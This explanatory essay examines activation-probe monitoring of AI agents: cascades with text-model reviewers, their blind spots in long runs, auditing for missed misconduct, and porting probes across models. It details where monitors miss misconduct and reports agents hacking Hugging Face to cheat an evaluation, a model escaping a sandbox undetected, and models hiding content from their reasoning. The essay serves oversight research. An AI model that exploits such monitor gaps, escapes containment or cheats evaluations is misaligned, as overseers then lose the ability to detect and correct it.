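OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own agents. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026 to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. SecurityWeek reported in August that OpenAI was restructuring its research infrastructure and that activation classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity at every sampled token. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of this monitoring system, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

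This deployment is the closest to long inference. "Every sampled token" presumably means every token the model generates, so late in a long task the probes read activations that depend on much of the model's own reasoning. OpenAI is well placed to measure error rates by how far into a task each false alarm or miss occurred, and those figures would be very useful.

Goodfire, the vendor, says its reward-hacking probes allow real-time detection at scale, but its figures come from agent benchmarks, not from a customer's live traffic. The probes it built for Rakuten did run in a live product, but they were built to detect personal details, not misconduct.

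### How a cascade works

A cascade runs the probe on every request and a larger text model on a small share of them. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the operator sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the text model, whose verdict is final. In Anthropic's design, lightweight classifiers escalate suspicious exchanges, not just uncertain ones.

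For example, suppose 100,000 requests include 1,000 attacks, and the probe sorts them as follows.

| Probe score | Attacks | Harmless requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | 100 | 91,000 | Cleared |
| Between the thresholds | 200 | 7,800 | Sent to the text model |
| Above the upper threshold | 700 | 200 | Flagged |

If the text model catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests it reads, it catches another 180 attacks and raises another 78 false alarms, bringing the cascade's totals to 880 attacks caught and 278 false alarms. Running the text model on all 100,000 requests would catch 900 attacks but raise 990 false alarms and cost about twelve times as much. The cascade's real advantage is probably smaller, since requests that are hard for the probe are often hard for the text model too.

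Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that deferred about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error, on their weighted measure, than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Deferring more than the best amount raised the error, presumably because Flash then replaced correct probe verdicts with wrong ones. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

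The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the ranking could easily change on new data. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best deferral rate using the test results. They argue that this does little harm when only one number varies, which seems fair, but it still makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. The cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

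### A confidently wrong probe never defers

In the example, the cascade never sends the text model the 100 attacks that score below the lower threshold, so it can't catch more than 90% of attacks, however good the text model is.

This limit matters a lot for unusual internal states. A score between the two thresholds means that the activation is near the probe's boundary, not that it is unlike the training data. An unfamiliar activation can get an extreme score, and the cascade then treats the case as clear-cut. A cascade built on Haralambiev's second probe would have cleared the "fanatic" at once.

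Averaging over many tokens causes the same problem even when every activation is ordinary. In the earlier example with 50 harmful tokens, a monitor with a single threshold at 0 missed the text once it was longer than 250 tokens. A cascade that defers every average between −0.5 and 0.5 sends the text to the text model at lengths of up to 500 tokens and clears it beyond that. The cascade therefore doubles the length at which the harmful text starts to be missed, but real prompts can be a thousand times longer.

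An operator can reduce the risk by changing which cases the monitor defers to the text model. One rule, which takes little compute, is to defer any score above or below the range in the validation data. Another is to defer activations far from the probe's training set, but that could send nearly every long run to the text model and remove most of the compute savings. The extra compute may still be justified for agents with access to important systems.

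The share of traffic that the cascade defers can also show that scores have shifted, and measuring it takes no labels. For example, the scores have shifted if a cascade defers 8% of short chats and 25% of long agent runs. A steady share is only weak evidence that the monitor still catches attacks, because missed attacks are too rare to change the share.

OpenAI's extra layers may not remove the limit. If each layer examines only what the previous one passes on, the whole system misses any misconduct that the probes miss. A layer that also reviews some runs regardless of their probe scores would catch some of it.

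### The harmful cases nobody found

An operator can investigate a live monitor's alarms and find what share were correct. Recall, the share of harmful cases the monitor catches, is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the harmful cases that raised no alarm. A probe could therefore miss half of all sabotage in long runs without the operator's records showing any errors.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* discusses this problem for monitors that review transcripts after the event. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose a monitor catches all of 200 obvious cases and none of 300 subtle ones. It would match every employee report but catch only 40% of all cases. Even if employees' reports were a fair sample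 of all misconduct, 20 matches out of 20 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

Auditing unflagged traffic is a direct way to look for harmful runs that a monitor missed, but it needs large samples. Suppose a monitor has found 900 harmful runs among 10 million, and reviewers find nothing wrong in 10,000 unflagged runs picked at random. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the unflagged runs, or about 3,000, could still be harmful. The monitor's recall could therefore be as low as 23%.

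Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by sampling more of the long runs, the runs with unusual activations and the runs that scored just below the threshold. They would then weight each one to correct for its higher chance of selection. This would also directly test whether the probe misses more in unusual states. But reviewers can find only what they recognise, and subtle sabotage in a 200-step run is hard to spot.

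Planted attacks avoid the recognition problem because the operator knows where they are. OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks and recorded incidents, and also audits internal traffic. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts. GovAI points out that Anthropic doesn't report how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer, since later filters can discard them. If a monitor flags 95% of planted attacks and two later filters each keep 80% of the attacks they receive, reviewers see only about 61%. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share that reaches reviewers, along with the share of model outputs they monitor.

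Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of attack testers thought to plant. They can also be unrealistic in ways that affect a probe more than a text monitor. A replayed transcript contains the right words, but the model processing it never chose the misconduct, so its activations may differ. To test the effect of long inference, a company could take honest runs of many lengths and instruct the model to carry out the same small act of sabotage at the end of each. If recall then fell with length, the type of attack would be unlikely to explain it.

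### Moving a probe to an updated model

An audit of one model may not hold for the next, because an update can change the activations that a probe reads. For misuse probes, the developer usually runs the old labelled prompts through the new model and fits the probe again. The labels stay correct because whether a prompt is a request for malware doesn't depend on the model. Labels for deception may not carry over, since they depend on what the new model believes.

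Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, move probes between models without new labels. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. For each new text, they join the activations from all layers into one vector and measure its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor. These angles are the probe's only input, so with 300 anchors it receives 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model.

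Suppose one model represents two anchor texts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new text as (1, 1), which is at 45° to both anchors. If a second model has the same arrangement rotated by 90°, both angles are still 45°. A probe that reads these angles therefore gives the same score in both models, while an ordinary linear probe could give very different scores.

Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model, froze them and applied them to another. For each target, they chose the source model whose probe worked best on the other source models, so they needed no labels from the target. The table gives some of their results.

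| What the probe predicts | AUROC, same model | AUROC, moved | Share of the advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct answer, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |

Across the tasks tested, probes moved to another model kept at least 85% of that advantage on average. Probes on angles also held up better than standard probes after model updates. But a moved probe sometimes failed on a model whose own activations contained a strong signal, and an operator with no labels from that model might not notice the failure. A moved probe also needs a new threshold, but an operator can set one for a given false-positive rate using only harmless examples, which are much easier to collect than verified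 examples of deception.

A linear probe that reads angles could be useful in long runs because its score is limited, since an angle can't exceed 180°, and doesn't change if an activation is multiplied by four. This would protect the probe if activations simply grew with context, as Goodfire observed in its work for Rakuten, but not if they changed direction. Bakker and Louizos didn't seriously test this, because their main maths experiment used only the first 128 tokens of each solution and their safety experiments used ordinary replies to single prompts.

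### If text monitors get weaker

Probes will matter more if text monitors stop working well, which the UK AI Security Institute thinks is likely. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature for *Loss of Oversight*, which the institute published in May 2026. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that will probably erode unless developers act. One such property is that today's models often reason in readable text.

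They also considered whether white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, could compensate. Taylor summarises their answer as "a promising backstop", but not yet a mature one. Some production systems are starting to use linear probes, while more advanced techniques remain experimental. Taylor's summary seems about right, given how little the companies running probes have published about what the probes miss.

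In December, the institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. The abstract describes monitors that are language models reading an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and doesn't mention activation probes. The findings therefore strengthen the case for having an alternative to text monitors, but they don't show that probes are a good one.

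凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models tested earlier could only manage problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Longer reasoning may therefore help a text monitor, at least for now, by giving the model more chances to include what it was told to leave out.

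In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

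Probes become more useful but also harder to build if a model can plan without writing the plan down. Developers then lose the kind of written evidence that Cooney and colleagues used to confirm that their models were lying.

Silent reasoning could also put a model in an unusual internal state without a long written trace. If a model silently does work that would take a student 40 minutes, its activations may be unlike those of a model that writes out each step, and most existing probes were trained on neither kind of activations. Researchers could test this with fairly little effort by giving one model the same tasks with and without written reasoning and comparing a probe's errors on the final answers.
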